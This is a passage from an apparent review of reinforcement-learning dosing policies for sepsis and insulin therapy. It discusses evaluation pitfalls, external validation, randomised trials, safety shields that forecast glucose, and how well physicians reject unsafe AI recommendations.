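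The OVISS databases may show the same problem. At the onset of shock, 57% of patients at UPMC were on a ventilator, compared with 8% in eICU and 1% in MIMIC-IV. Some of that gap may reflect sicker patients, but some could come from differences in how hospitals or databases record ventilation. A policy that uses ventilation as an input can't distinguish between these explanations. Murray and colleagues add that researchers can't reliably identify septic shock by the study's definition in MIMIC-IV and eICU, so the external groups may include patients who did not have the condition.

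### One hour or four

Sun and Tang tested the long-standing criticism of four-hour windows by training policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, keeping the patients and the rest of the method the same. Their algorithm ruled out treatments that clinicians seldom chose in similar states. They also took the patient's condition from one window and the treatment from the next, so that a treatment could not influence the measurements used to choose it.

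To make the comparison fair, each policy's doses were converted to the other step lengths, and all the policies were evaluated on the same records. A policy's score is the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under it. The clinicians' score was 94.1%.

| Steps used in training | Score on one-hour records | Effective sample size | Score on four-hour records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
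| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the advantage is modest. On four-hour records, the first three policies were almost indistinguishable. On one-hour records, the policy with the smallest effective sample size scored highest. More generally, estimated survival approached 100% as the effective sample size shrank. The ranking of the step lengths also changed when the researchers used a neural network to model clinicians' habits during training.

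Shorter time steps describe the patient better but make a policy harder to evaluate, because the policy has more chances to depart from what clinicians did. Even the two-hour policy had an effective sample size of just 47, from roughly 2,750 test patients. The study also excluded stays shorter than eight hours, which removed some patients who recovered or died quickly.

Clinicians don't make decisions on a fixed schedule. They may return after ten minutes if a patient is deteriorating, or leave a stable patient for several hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found, in a simple grid world and a diabetes simulator, that policies trained on regular intervals adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. It also found that retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness if the test records had been forced into the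 same regular intervals. The study did not involve sepsis, but sepsis researchers usually prepare both their training and test data this way, so their evaluations would likely miss the same weakness.

### Language models as treatment policies

The newest sepsis policies use language models. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation*, fine-tuned one to read a patient's measurements as text and imitate clinicians' choices among the usual 25 treatments. At each decision, the language model proposes eight candidates, which may include duplicates. A separate numerical model estimates the long-term value of each and selects one, favoring candidates on which its internal estimates agree. Another language model then writes an explanation, which cannot affect the choice.

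On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above clinicians (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale where death scores −1 and survival scores 1. A real gain of that size would cut deaths from 15% to about 5%. But the same method gave a policy of random treatments −1.5 and one version of the language-model policy 1.02, both impossible on this scale. Such results are unsurprising because the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from clinicians' estimated habits, and they make the estimated gain hard to trust.

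A numerical model trained to imitate clinicians gave similar estimated values once the researchers added the same selection step, so the language model was not the source of the gain. The text interface may still help doctors review the advice. In one example, the policy recommended a large volume of fluid although the patient had stable blood pressure and normal lactate and had already received a lot of fluid. A doctor who sees those facts beside the recommendation can question it. However, the model writes a fluent explanation for whatever treatment the selector has chosen, which could make poor advice more persuasive.

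Pei and colleagues also tested the policy at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing, where 34% of 571 patients died, compared with 15% in the American test group. They left the language model unchanged, retrained the numerical parts on local records, and restricted the policy to vasopressor doses. The estimated advantage over clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. A random policy, constrained like the others to stay closer to clinicians' practice, scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians. Because the evaluation didn't distinguish clinicians from near-random dosing, it can't establish that the new policy is safe in that hospital.

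### Studies at the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers planned two bedside studies, XP1 and XP2, but no results from either appear to have been published by December 2026. There also appears to be no published randomised trial of any sepsis treatment policy learned from patient records. Trials of sepsis warning systems don't test such policies, because these systems alert doctors that a patient may have sepsis and leave the treatment to them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still treats most outputs of learned treatment policies as hypotheses and calls for prospective studies with safety outcomes.

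A trial of the OVISS policy would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 41% to 36%, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. It would need more than 9,000 in each if the true effect were closer to that in the earlier vasopressin trials, with deaths falling only to 39%. Those figures assume that doctors in the policy group follow the policy's advice. If they followed it for only half the patients who could benefit, the difference between the groups would halve and the trial would need roughly four times as many people.

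## Taking a dosing policy to new patients

Insulin dosing policies have progressed further than sepsis policies, partly because they are easier to test. A glucose sensor shows within hours whether a dose worked, specialists broadly agree on a target range, and a trial can measure glucose in every patient instead of waiting to count deaths.

Developers can order their tests so that early failures hurt nobody. They run the policy on simulated patients, then on records from a hospital that supplied no training data. Experts rate its doses without knowing who or what chose them. Clinicians then use it under supervision on a few patients. Finally, a randomised trial compares it with ordinary care. Developers can see what follows the policy's own doses in a simulator but not in hospital records, although the simulated patients are invented. Only the trial can show whether patients do better with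 the policy than without it.

### Simulated patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies trained under a safety limit stay safe when used on new patients. Their simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and can model each of them with type 1 diabetes and an insulin pump, type 2 and a pump, or type 2 without a pump. For each of the nine combinations of age group and condition, they trained a policy on one simulated person and tested it, with no further training, on the other nine in that age group. They did this with eight algorithms designed to keep a policy within a safety limit. The table shows the average time in range.

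| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Training patient | Unseen patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | Projects each update back towards the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | −12 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained updates with simpler gradients | 88.1% | 75.4% | −13 |
| CPO | Trust region | 87.3% | 76.7% | −11 |
| PPO-Lag | Lagrangian penalty | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10 |
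| RCPO | Penalised reward | 83.0% | 74.1% | −9 |
| TRPO-Lag | Trust region with Lagrangian penalty | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8 |
| PCPO | Trust region, then projection | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points on new patients. For CPO, the loss was about two and a half hours a day. PCPO lost nothing, but it had already failed on its training patient. The best and worst of the other seven were less than 7 points apart in training and less than 4 apart on new patients, so the change of patient affected results more than the choice of algorithm did.

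Kwon and colleagues also used a risk index, which scores each glucose reading by its distance from a safe middle value. They aimed for an average index below 5 and a time in range above 80%. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the other patients. But neither measure distinguishes low glucose from high. Readings of 70 and 180 mg/dL both score about 7.7 on the index, so an overdosed patient and an underdosed one can look equally unsafe.

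This is a severe test because the policy trains on only one person. Nothing in its training shows that insulin sensitivity varies between people, so it can dose all adults as if they responded like that one. The simulated adults weigh between 63 and 111 kg, so a dose that suits one may be far too large for another. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate a shortage of patient data, whereas most clinical policies learn from thousands of people. The test runs also lasted seven days, while the training runs lasted one, so some of the loss may come from errors that build up over a week.

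In another respect, the test is easier than treating real patients. The simulator includes exercise, sensor noise and patients who ignore advice, but it uses the same equations for everyone with the same type of diabetes, changing only the parameter values. A real patient may also catch an infection or start taking steroids. A shield that checked each dose recovered part of the loss for most of the algorithms, but it was also tuned and tested in the simulator.

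### Records from another hospital

To support the development of dosing policies, Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 dosing decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They counted a decision each time staff measured glucose, because clinicians would most likely ask for advice then. The clinician could leave the rate alone, change it or stop the drip.

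This keeps the irregular timing of real care, which affects what a policy learns. Frost and Harris discounted future rewards by 5% per decision in one version of their training and by 0.1% per minute in another. The two discounts are the same if the next glucose check comes 51 minutes later. If it comes after four hours, the next reward keeps 95% of its weight in the first version and 79% in the second. They found that this choice changed the policies' estimated value, even though the patients, inputs and possible actions were identical.

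The dataset cannot show whether a policy works elsewhere, because every patient came from the same US hospital. Frost and Harris warn that a policy trained on these records may be hard to check against another dataset. They also removed changes of more than 5.5 units an hour as outliers, so the records provide little evidence about situations in which a clinician thought a drastic change was necessary.

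*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after a heart operation. For each dose, the policy learns the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, so it can take into account a small chance of a very bad result. The researchers trained it on 5,228 patients in the Boston records and tested it on 920 others from the same source. They also tested it externally, on 649 patients from other US hospitals.

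Using fitted Q-evaluation, Desman and colleagues estimated that GLUCOSE would earn 1.29 more reward points than clinicians in the Boston test group and 0.39 more in the external group, less than a third of the Boston advantage. Part of this drop is probably unrelated to the new hospitals, because the researchers had trained 200 policies and kept the one that scored best on the 920 Boston patients, which likely inflated the Boston estimate.

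The two groups also differed in their recorded diagnoses. Clinicians had recorded heart failure in 27% of the Boston patients and 8% of the external ones, and a history of high blood pressure in 62% and 27%, respectively. Because the patients were having similar operations, differences this large may reflect record-keeping as well as health. GLUCOSE relies heavily on a score that adds up a patient's other illnesses, so if a hospital records fewer diagnoses, its patients' scores would make them seem healthier than they are.

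Records can also support claims that their own numbers contradict. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained an insulin policy on eight weeks of data from 12 people. They call it effective because it achieved a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL and 64% time in range. These are the outputs of a model, since nobody took the recommended doses. Suppose both figures describe the same readings, and let $h$ be the share above 180 mg/dL. The readings in range are at least 70, so

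$$80 \ge 0.64 \times 70 + 180h,$$

which means that $h$ is at most 20%. The other 16% or more must lie below 70 mg/dL, at least four times the usual 4% limit. A policy that really produced these readings would be dangerous.

### Comparing doses with experts' doses

Desman and colleagues next asked two senior endocrinologists to choose hourly doses for ten patients from each dataset. The endocrinologists saw each patient's whole record, including the doses given and the glucose levels that followed. The average of their doses served as the reference. The table gives the mean difference from this reference, in units of insulin, for GLUCOSE, the treating clinicians, and three groups of hospital staff who also chose doses with hindsight.

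| Who chose the dose | Boston patients | External patients |
|---|---|---|
| Senior intensive-care doctors | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Junior intensive-care doctors | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| Treating clinicians | 1.97 | 2.24 |

GLUCOSE's error more than doubled in the external patients, and its lead over the treating clinicians shrank from 1.07 units to 0.34. Poor transfer is one explanation, but the senior doctors' error nearly doubled too, and their dosing didn't depend on GLUCOSE's training data. The external patients may have been harder to dose, or the two endocrinologists' reference doses may have been less typical of what other specialists would choose. With ten patients in each group, a few unusual cases could also account for much of the change.

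Even a small mean error would not show that patients benefit. The mean also hides how the mistakes are distributed. A policy that is off by one unit in each of 24 hours has a mean error of 1.0, and so does a policy that matches the reference for 23 hours and then gives 24 units too much, which could kill the patient. An overdose and an underdose of the same size also count equally.

The endocrinologists' doses are also a limited reference, because the endocrinologists knew how each patient had responded to the doses actually given, but not how the patient would have responded to the doses they or GLUCOSE chose.

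The largest disagreements occurred at glucose levels around 140 mg/dL, near the bottom of the range recommended in intensive care. In those cases, clinicians in Boston gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin, and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The smaller dose looks sensible at that level, but it could let glucose climb if clinicians gave more because the patient had just started feeding or a drug that raises glucose. The comparison does not show whether clinicians had such a reason.

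Two other senior doctors then rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing which came from the software. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as the senior doctors'. Blinding stops reviewers from marking a plan up or down because it came from software, but it does not remove the effect of habits they share with the clinicians in the training data.

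RL-DITR, the type 2 diabetes policy described earlier, went through a similar review. Wang and colleagues showed a panel of three experts paired plans for patients at a second hospital, one from the policy and one from the treating physician. The panel preferred the policy's plan 64% of the time, and 66% of the time when it judged the same cases again at least two weeks later. The preference was therefore stable, but the review did not measure the plans' effect on patients' glucose.

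### Supervised use on a few patients

After the blinded reviews, Wang and colleagues installed RL-DITR in a hospital's computer system and had endocrinologists assess its plans at the bedside for 20 patients. They then ran the trial that made the policy known, in which it guided insulin dosing for 16 inpatients for five days. Physicians could reject its recommendations but accepted 90% of them.

Between the first and last 24 hours, mean finger-prick glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL). Time in range rose from 61% to 86%, and time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

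In 2023 this was valuable evidence that a policy trained with reinforcement learning could run on a ward without obvious harm. It was weak evidence of benefit, because every patient received the policy's advice and there was no comparison group. People enter such wards when their glucose is poorly controlled, and regular hospital meals and daily attention from specialists would probably lower it anyway. None of the sixteen patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

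The patients also resembled those in the training records. Wang and colleagues had excluded anyone taking steroids that weaken insulin's effect from those records, and had studied people without acute illness or surgery. A general ward contains many patients who take these steroids, are acutely ill or are having surgery, and the trial offers no evidence about them.

*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) addressed a narrower problem in people with type 1 diabetes. They need more insulin for a fatty meal and less for a meal before exercise, but the right adjustment differs from person to person, so the system learns it for each user. The registry entry, *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, lists 15 participants. Like the RL-DITR study, this study was a proof of concept,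 and far too small to establish how often such a system causes harm.

### Randomised trials of insulin advice

The best trial evidence in hospitals comes from a team that shares members with the RL-DITR team. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to one of two groups. In one, software recommended each day's insulin doses and physicians confirmed them on their morning round. In the other, endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses. Ying and colleagues describe the software as a machine-learning system, not as reinforcement learning, so their result does not validate RL-DITR.

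Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, a difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The aim was to show noninferiority, meaning that the software was worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance, here 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The result met this standard because the lower end of the interval was above −6. Patients in both groups spent about 3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and none had a glucose level below 40.

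Matching experienced specialists is a high standard, and a hospital with few specialists might benefit more from the software. But the trial tested the software with physicians reviewing its recommendations. They accepted 752 of 760, which suggests that the results came mostly from the software, though the eight they rejected may have been the dangerous ones. The trial also excluded people with severe infections or kidney disease and those having surgery. No severe episodes occurred among roughly 75 patients, but in a group that small, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

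The clearest gain from adapting to each person outside hospital comes from a Canadian trial. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) gave 84 adults with type 1 diabetes a phone app that calculates injections. For half of them, an algorithm also revised the app's settings each week using the past week's glucose readings. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months, had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% in the adaptive group and 8.5% in the other. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.75.

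Patients' doses changed in such different ways that one rule would have suited the group poorly. By the final week, the algorithm had raised both background and mealtime insulin for 12 of the 42 people in the adaptive group, lowered both for 11, and raised one and lowered the other for the rest. Any accumulated change of more than 30% needed approval from a member of staff, and staff approved all 50 such changes.

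The sensor data, however, showed no difference between the groups in time in range or time with low glucose. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference and that its early-model sensors were inaccurate. Participants also knew which version they had. The trial therefore supports a modest improvement in average glucose but does not show that weekly adaptation reduces dangerous lows.

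Other adaptive systems have done no better than fixed ones. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials, including two of mealtime dose calculators that learn from a person's similar past meals. One of these, ABC4D, did not improve time in range. People accepted 79% of its recommendations, compared with 94% from an ordinary calculator, so they did not take many of its personalised doses. With the other, PEPPER, time in range was 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for an ordinary calculator, a difference that could be due to chance. The PEPPER trial stopped early when a manufacturer discontinued one of the devices used in it.

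The most striking result in the review came from a voice assistant that did not use a learned policy. It asked people with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose and adjusted their background insulin according to rules that clinicians had approved. After eight weeks, 81% had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% under standard care. The assistant adjusted the dose an average of seven times per person, while clinicians did so fewer than two times. The trial was small and relied on self-reported glucose values. Still, if a learned policy beats infrequent clinic visits, the reason may be that it adjusts doses more often. A fairer trial would compare the learned policy with a simple rule applied just as often.

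Rodrigues and colleagues searched for trials up to July 2026 and describe none of the seven systems as reinforcement learning. Their list omits the Canadian trial, but no randomised trial appears to have compared an insulin policy learned by reinforcement learning with ordinary care.

### Automated insulin delivery

Commercial automated insulin delivery systems link a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm, which adjusts the flow of insulin every five to ten minutes. According to Kobayati and colleagues, these systems improve glucose control and quality of life compared with ordinary pump therapy.

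These systems change the dose much more often than the rule that sets it. Some products also revise their estimate of a person's daily needs from recent use, but the underlying control method stays the same. As *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) explains, most systems still require users to estimate the carbohydrate in a meal and give the dose for it. If a user enters 30 grams for a meal that contains 90, the pump has to correct the error afterwards.

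Adjusting doses frequently helps with new patients. If a person is unusually sensitive to insulin, the pump can cut the flow as soon as the sensor shows falling glucose, though it cannot take back insulin already given. A system that revises doses once a week could repeat the same overdose for days.

In closed-loop insulin delivery, neural networks have mainly been used to copy existing controllers. In one trial covered by Rodrigues and colleagues, researchers trained a network on about 4.5 million simulated days of an established algorithm's decisions. Adults with type 1 diabetes then used each version for 20 hours in a hotel. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed about a sixth of the original's computing time. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) concludes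 that, in the near term, machine learning may make proven controllers more efficient rather than replace them. Copying has a safety advantage because researchers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare every dose, but the network also inherits the original's weaknesses.

A related system, AIDANET, can run without information about meals. Six adults used it at home for a week with remote safety monitoring. Their glucose was in range 68% of the time when they announced no meals and 71% of the time when they used a simplified form of meal announcement. Six people are too few to show whether that difference is real or how well the system would work in a wider population.

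Reinforcement learning might eventually handle unannounced meals by learning each person's pattern. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes one such policy, tested on virtual patients. Full automation would also remove the physician who confirmed each day's doses in the Chinese trial and the staff who approved large changes in the Canadian one. A bad recommendation could then reach the patient within minutes unless the software stopped it.

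## Checking each recommendation before it reaches the patient

Software separate from the policy can stop a dangerous dose by applying a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, or by forecasting the dose's effect on the patient. Researchers call this kind of check a shield. A clinician who can refuse the recommendation is another safeguard, and often the main one in intensive care. These checks operate while the policy is in use, so they can catch errors in recommendations for patients unlike those in the training data.

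### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, such as the dose caps described earlier, needs no model of the patient. Low-glucose suspension, unlike a cap, responds to the patient's condition. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes an early commercial version, which stopped the pump for up to two hours if the sensor detected low glucose and the user did not respond to the alarm. Because this version acts only once glucose is low, it makes lows less severe but does not prevent them.

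A three-month trial randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and night-time lows to a pump with this kind of rule or a similar pump without it. Endocrine Today (2013) reported that night-time lows, measured by depth and duration together, were 37.5% smaller with the rule, while HbA1c was similar. *Threshold-based insulin-pump interruption for reduction of hypoglycemia* (2013) reported that four people had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the comparison group. Across 1,438 two-hour suspensions at night, glucose averaged 93 mg/dL afterwards, so the pause did not usually send it too high.

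Later pumps stop insulin before glucose gets low. Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children*, tested one that does so when the trend in sensor readings predicts a low. Each of 103 people used it for three weeks and an ordinary sensor-linked pump for another three. They spent a mean of 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with suspension and 4.5% without, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Mean glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods.

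Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, reviewed 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, ten of them randomised, and concluded that suspension meaningfully reduces the risk of lows. They note that the participants lacked diversity in ethnicity, access to care and other illnesses, so the size of the benefit is less certain in other populations.

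Suspension works partly because a short pause in insulin is a fairly safe fallback. A false alarm may raise glucose for a few hours. Another review, *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, reports a slight increase in high glucose with threshold suspension. Sepsis policies have no equally safe fallback, because needlessly pausing a vasopressor can cause dangerously low blood pressure within minutes.

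### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues built a shield for the insulin policies that had lost so much time in range on new simulated patients. The shield acts differently depending on the patient's current glucose.

| Current glucose | Shield's response |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Recommends rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and blocks insulin |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Makes no forecast and relies on the policy and fixed limits |
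| 80 mg/dL and above | Forecasts the result of each likely action and penalises those that look unsafe |

The rescue rule uses no forecast, so it still works when the predictor is wrong. When glucose is 80 mg/dL or higher, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every available amount of carbohydrate. It then forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair and flags the pair if glucose would fall below 80 at any point or rise above an upper threshold somewhat below 180.

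The predictor is a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose responses. For each patient, it finds the mix of responses that best fits recent readings, so it can adapt to a new person without retraining. Until it has enough of a patient's history to do this, only the fixed rules protect that patient.

The shield does not remove a flagged action. It changes the policy's probabilities to

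$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)},$$

where $M$ is 0 for an action that passes and −5, −10 or −15 for one that fails, depending on the algorithm. Suppose a policy gives a 90% chance to 4 units of insulin and 10% to 1 unit, and the shield flags the larger dose. With a penalty of −5, the chance of choosing 4 units falls to 5.7%. With −10, it falls to 0.04%. If the shield flags every candidate, the penalties shift probability towards doses it never examined. A fixed rule reduces that danger by penalising all but the two lowest dose levels when glucose is between 70 and 180.

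The shield deliberately uses no forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors near the boundary could make it recommend rescue carbohydrate repeatedly. The simulator still rejects insulin below 70, and the penalty on larger doses applies from 70 up. But a patient at 78 mg/dL whose glucose is falling fast gets no forecast, even though one could warn of a low early.

### What the guarantee covers

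Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for actions that the shield allows. Let $G_\tau(a)$ be the patient's true glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $\hat{G}_\tau(a)$ the forecast. The guarantee assumes that the forecast is rarely too high by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ at any point in the next $H$ minutes:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau \in [t,\,t+H]} \big(\hat{G}_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

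If the shield's lower threshold is $70 + \varepsilon$, an allowed action then satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(\min_{\tau \in [t,\,t+H]} G_\tau(a) \ge 70\Big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With a margin of 10, the check allows an action only if forecast glucose never drops below 80. If the forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose never drops below 70.

The result depends on the value of $\alpha$, which the experiments do not establish. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the predictor's typical error, measured on later days of simulated data. The typical error does not show how often the worst error in a two-hour forecast exceeds 10 mg/dL, especially in a new patient. The proof also treats flagged actions as forbidden, but the shield only makes them less likely.

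The probability $\alpha$ limits how often a dangerous dose gets past the forecast. Setting it to 1% doesn't mean that 99% of the doses that pass are safe. If a policy proposes 1,000 doses that would each take glucose down to 55, the forecast could wrongly clear about 10 of them, and all 10 would cause a low.

The risk of failure also adds up over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 decisions can be as high as $12 \times 1\% = 12\%$, or 11.4% if the failures are independent. Twelve two-hour forecasts cover one day, so keeping the daily risk to 5% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.4%. The simulated policies make 288 decisions a day, however, and at 1% each the same sum exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the daily risk.

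A response shift can break the assumption. Suppose the predictor has learned that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. At 170, it forecasts that 2 units will bring glucose to 90, and the shield allows the dose. But the patient has just stopped taking steroids, so one unit now lowers glucose by 60, and glucose actually falls to 50. The forecast is too high by 40, four times the margin, and it will be wrong in the same direction at the next dose. For this patient, $\alpha$ is close to 100% until the change shows up in recent readings. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could also invalidate the forecasts.

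A case-mix shift can also raise the average failure rate if the forecasts are worse for the group whose share grows, as in the earlier hospital example.

### Results in simulated patients

The next table shows how the shield changed time in range, in percentage points, for each training algorithm. The last column gives the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for people without a pump. A positive number in that column means less stable glucose.

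| Algorithm | Type 1, time in range | Type 2 with pump, time in range | Type 2 without pump, time in range | Type 2 without pump, variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
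| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

For CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield increased time in range by more than three hours a day. On unseen patients alone, the gains were 12.9 and 13.6 points. These are large improvements for a method that leaves the policy unchanged. But the predictor was trained on the same simulator used to test the shield, so its forecasts had an advantage they would not have with real patients.

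The shield can only adjust the probabilities of actions the policy already proposes, so it could not correct a bad policy. PCPO kept glucose in range less than half the time with or without it. The other clear weakness was glucose variability, which rose by 4 to 6 points for three algorithms in patients with type 2 diabetes without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute such increases to rescue carbohydrate, which prevents a dangerous low but makes glucose rise sharply. The event rates for PPO-Lag in unseen patients without a pump fit that explanation, with low-glucose events falling from 17.4% to 9.4% and high-glucose events rising from 0.3% to 1.8%.

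They also compared the shield with a set of fixed rules. Below 70 mg/dL, the rules force the patient to take carbohydrate and block insulin. When glucose is below 100 and falling, they block insulin doses. Above 250, they force a correcting dose unless at least 2 units of earlier insulin are still active. These are the results for unseen patients with type 1 diabetes:

| Policy and guard | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
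|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no guard | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasting shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no guard | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, forecasting shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented more lows than the forecasting shield for both policies, but they caused many more highs. Blocking insulin lets glucose climb, and the forced correction can then overshoot and cause a low. The low triggers more carbohydrate, and the cycle repeats. For PPO-Lag, overall control was worse than with no guard.

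A hospital whose safety limit covered only low glucose might still prefer the fixed rules, and one that also limited high glucose would probably prefer the forecast. The results don't show that low-glucose suspension harms real pump users. Pumps suspend the slow background supply of insulin, which the simulated policies don't control, and the simulated rules also force correcting doses. The trials of real pumps found fewer lows with little or no increase in high glucose.

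The shield triggered on 29% of CPO's decisions. A shield that triggers this often is effectively part of the treatment policy, so developers need to test the shield and the policy together.

### Clinicians who can refuse

Clinicians may have information that the software lacks, such as that a patient has just stopped eating. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well clinicians catch bad advice. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

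Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. The physician then saw a recommendation, chose doses again and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers had written four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for senior help as stops raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, but this assumes that a senior doctor is available and would reject the advice. A request for help doesn't prove that the physician had spotted the error, because physicians also asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations.

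Physicians with less than five years' intensive-care experience asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse, following a script, argued for it. Unsafe recommendations could also influence the physicians' own prescriptions. Physicians changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones, although those who made the largest changes tended to ask for a second opinion.

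The rarer unsafe advice is, the more safe recommendations physicians reject for each unsafe one they stop. In the simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe. If a real policy made 1,000 recommendations and only 10 were unsafe, then at the study's rates physicians would stop about 8 of those 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of the rejected advice might have been better than usual care, since a policy can only improve on clinicians by sometimes disagreeing with them.

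Physicians who see mostly good advice may also stop checking it closely. In the Chinese insulin trial described earlier, physicians accepted almost every recommendation, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the software was good or they were approving its advice out of habit. A hospital still has to find out whether its clinicians notice errors, whatever the law requires of human oversight.

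We can infer little about how physicians handle subtle errors from how they handle extreme, scripted ones. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Even before seeing any advice, the physicians prescribed widely different doses for the same patient, so a moderately harmful recommendation could fall within the range of ordinary practice. Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of them, showed that they looked longer at the software's screen when the advice was unsafe. They did not spend more time on the software's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. This suggests that many recognised a strange dose without investigating why it was wrong, which may not work when a harmful dose looks normal.

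The physicians also made only one decision per patient, without time pressure. The study therefore can't show whether they would notice a series of slightly excessive doses over a night, each reasonable on its own, or how they would perform while caring for several patients at once.

Using a forecasting shield and a physician together helps most when they miss different errors. If the shield misses 10% of unsafe doses and physicians miss 17%, only 1.7% get past both, provided the misses are unrelated. But they may well be related. If a patient is unusually sensitive to insulin and nobody has recorded it, a modest overdose can pass the shield's forecast and also look normal to the physician.

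## Letting a policy learn during a trial or in routine care

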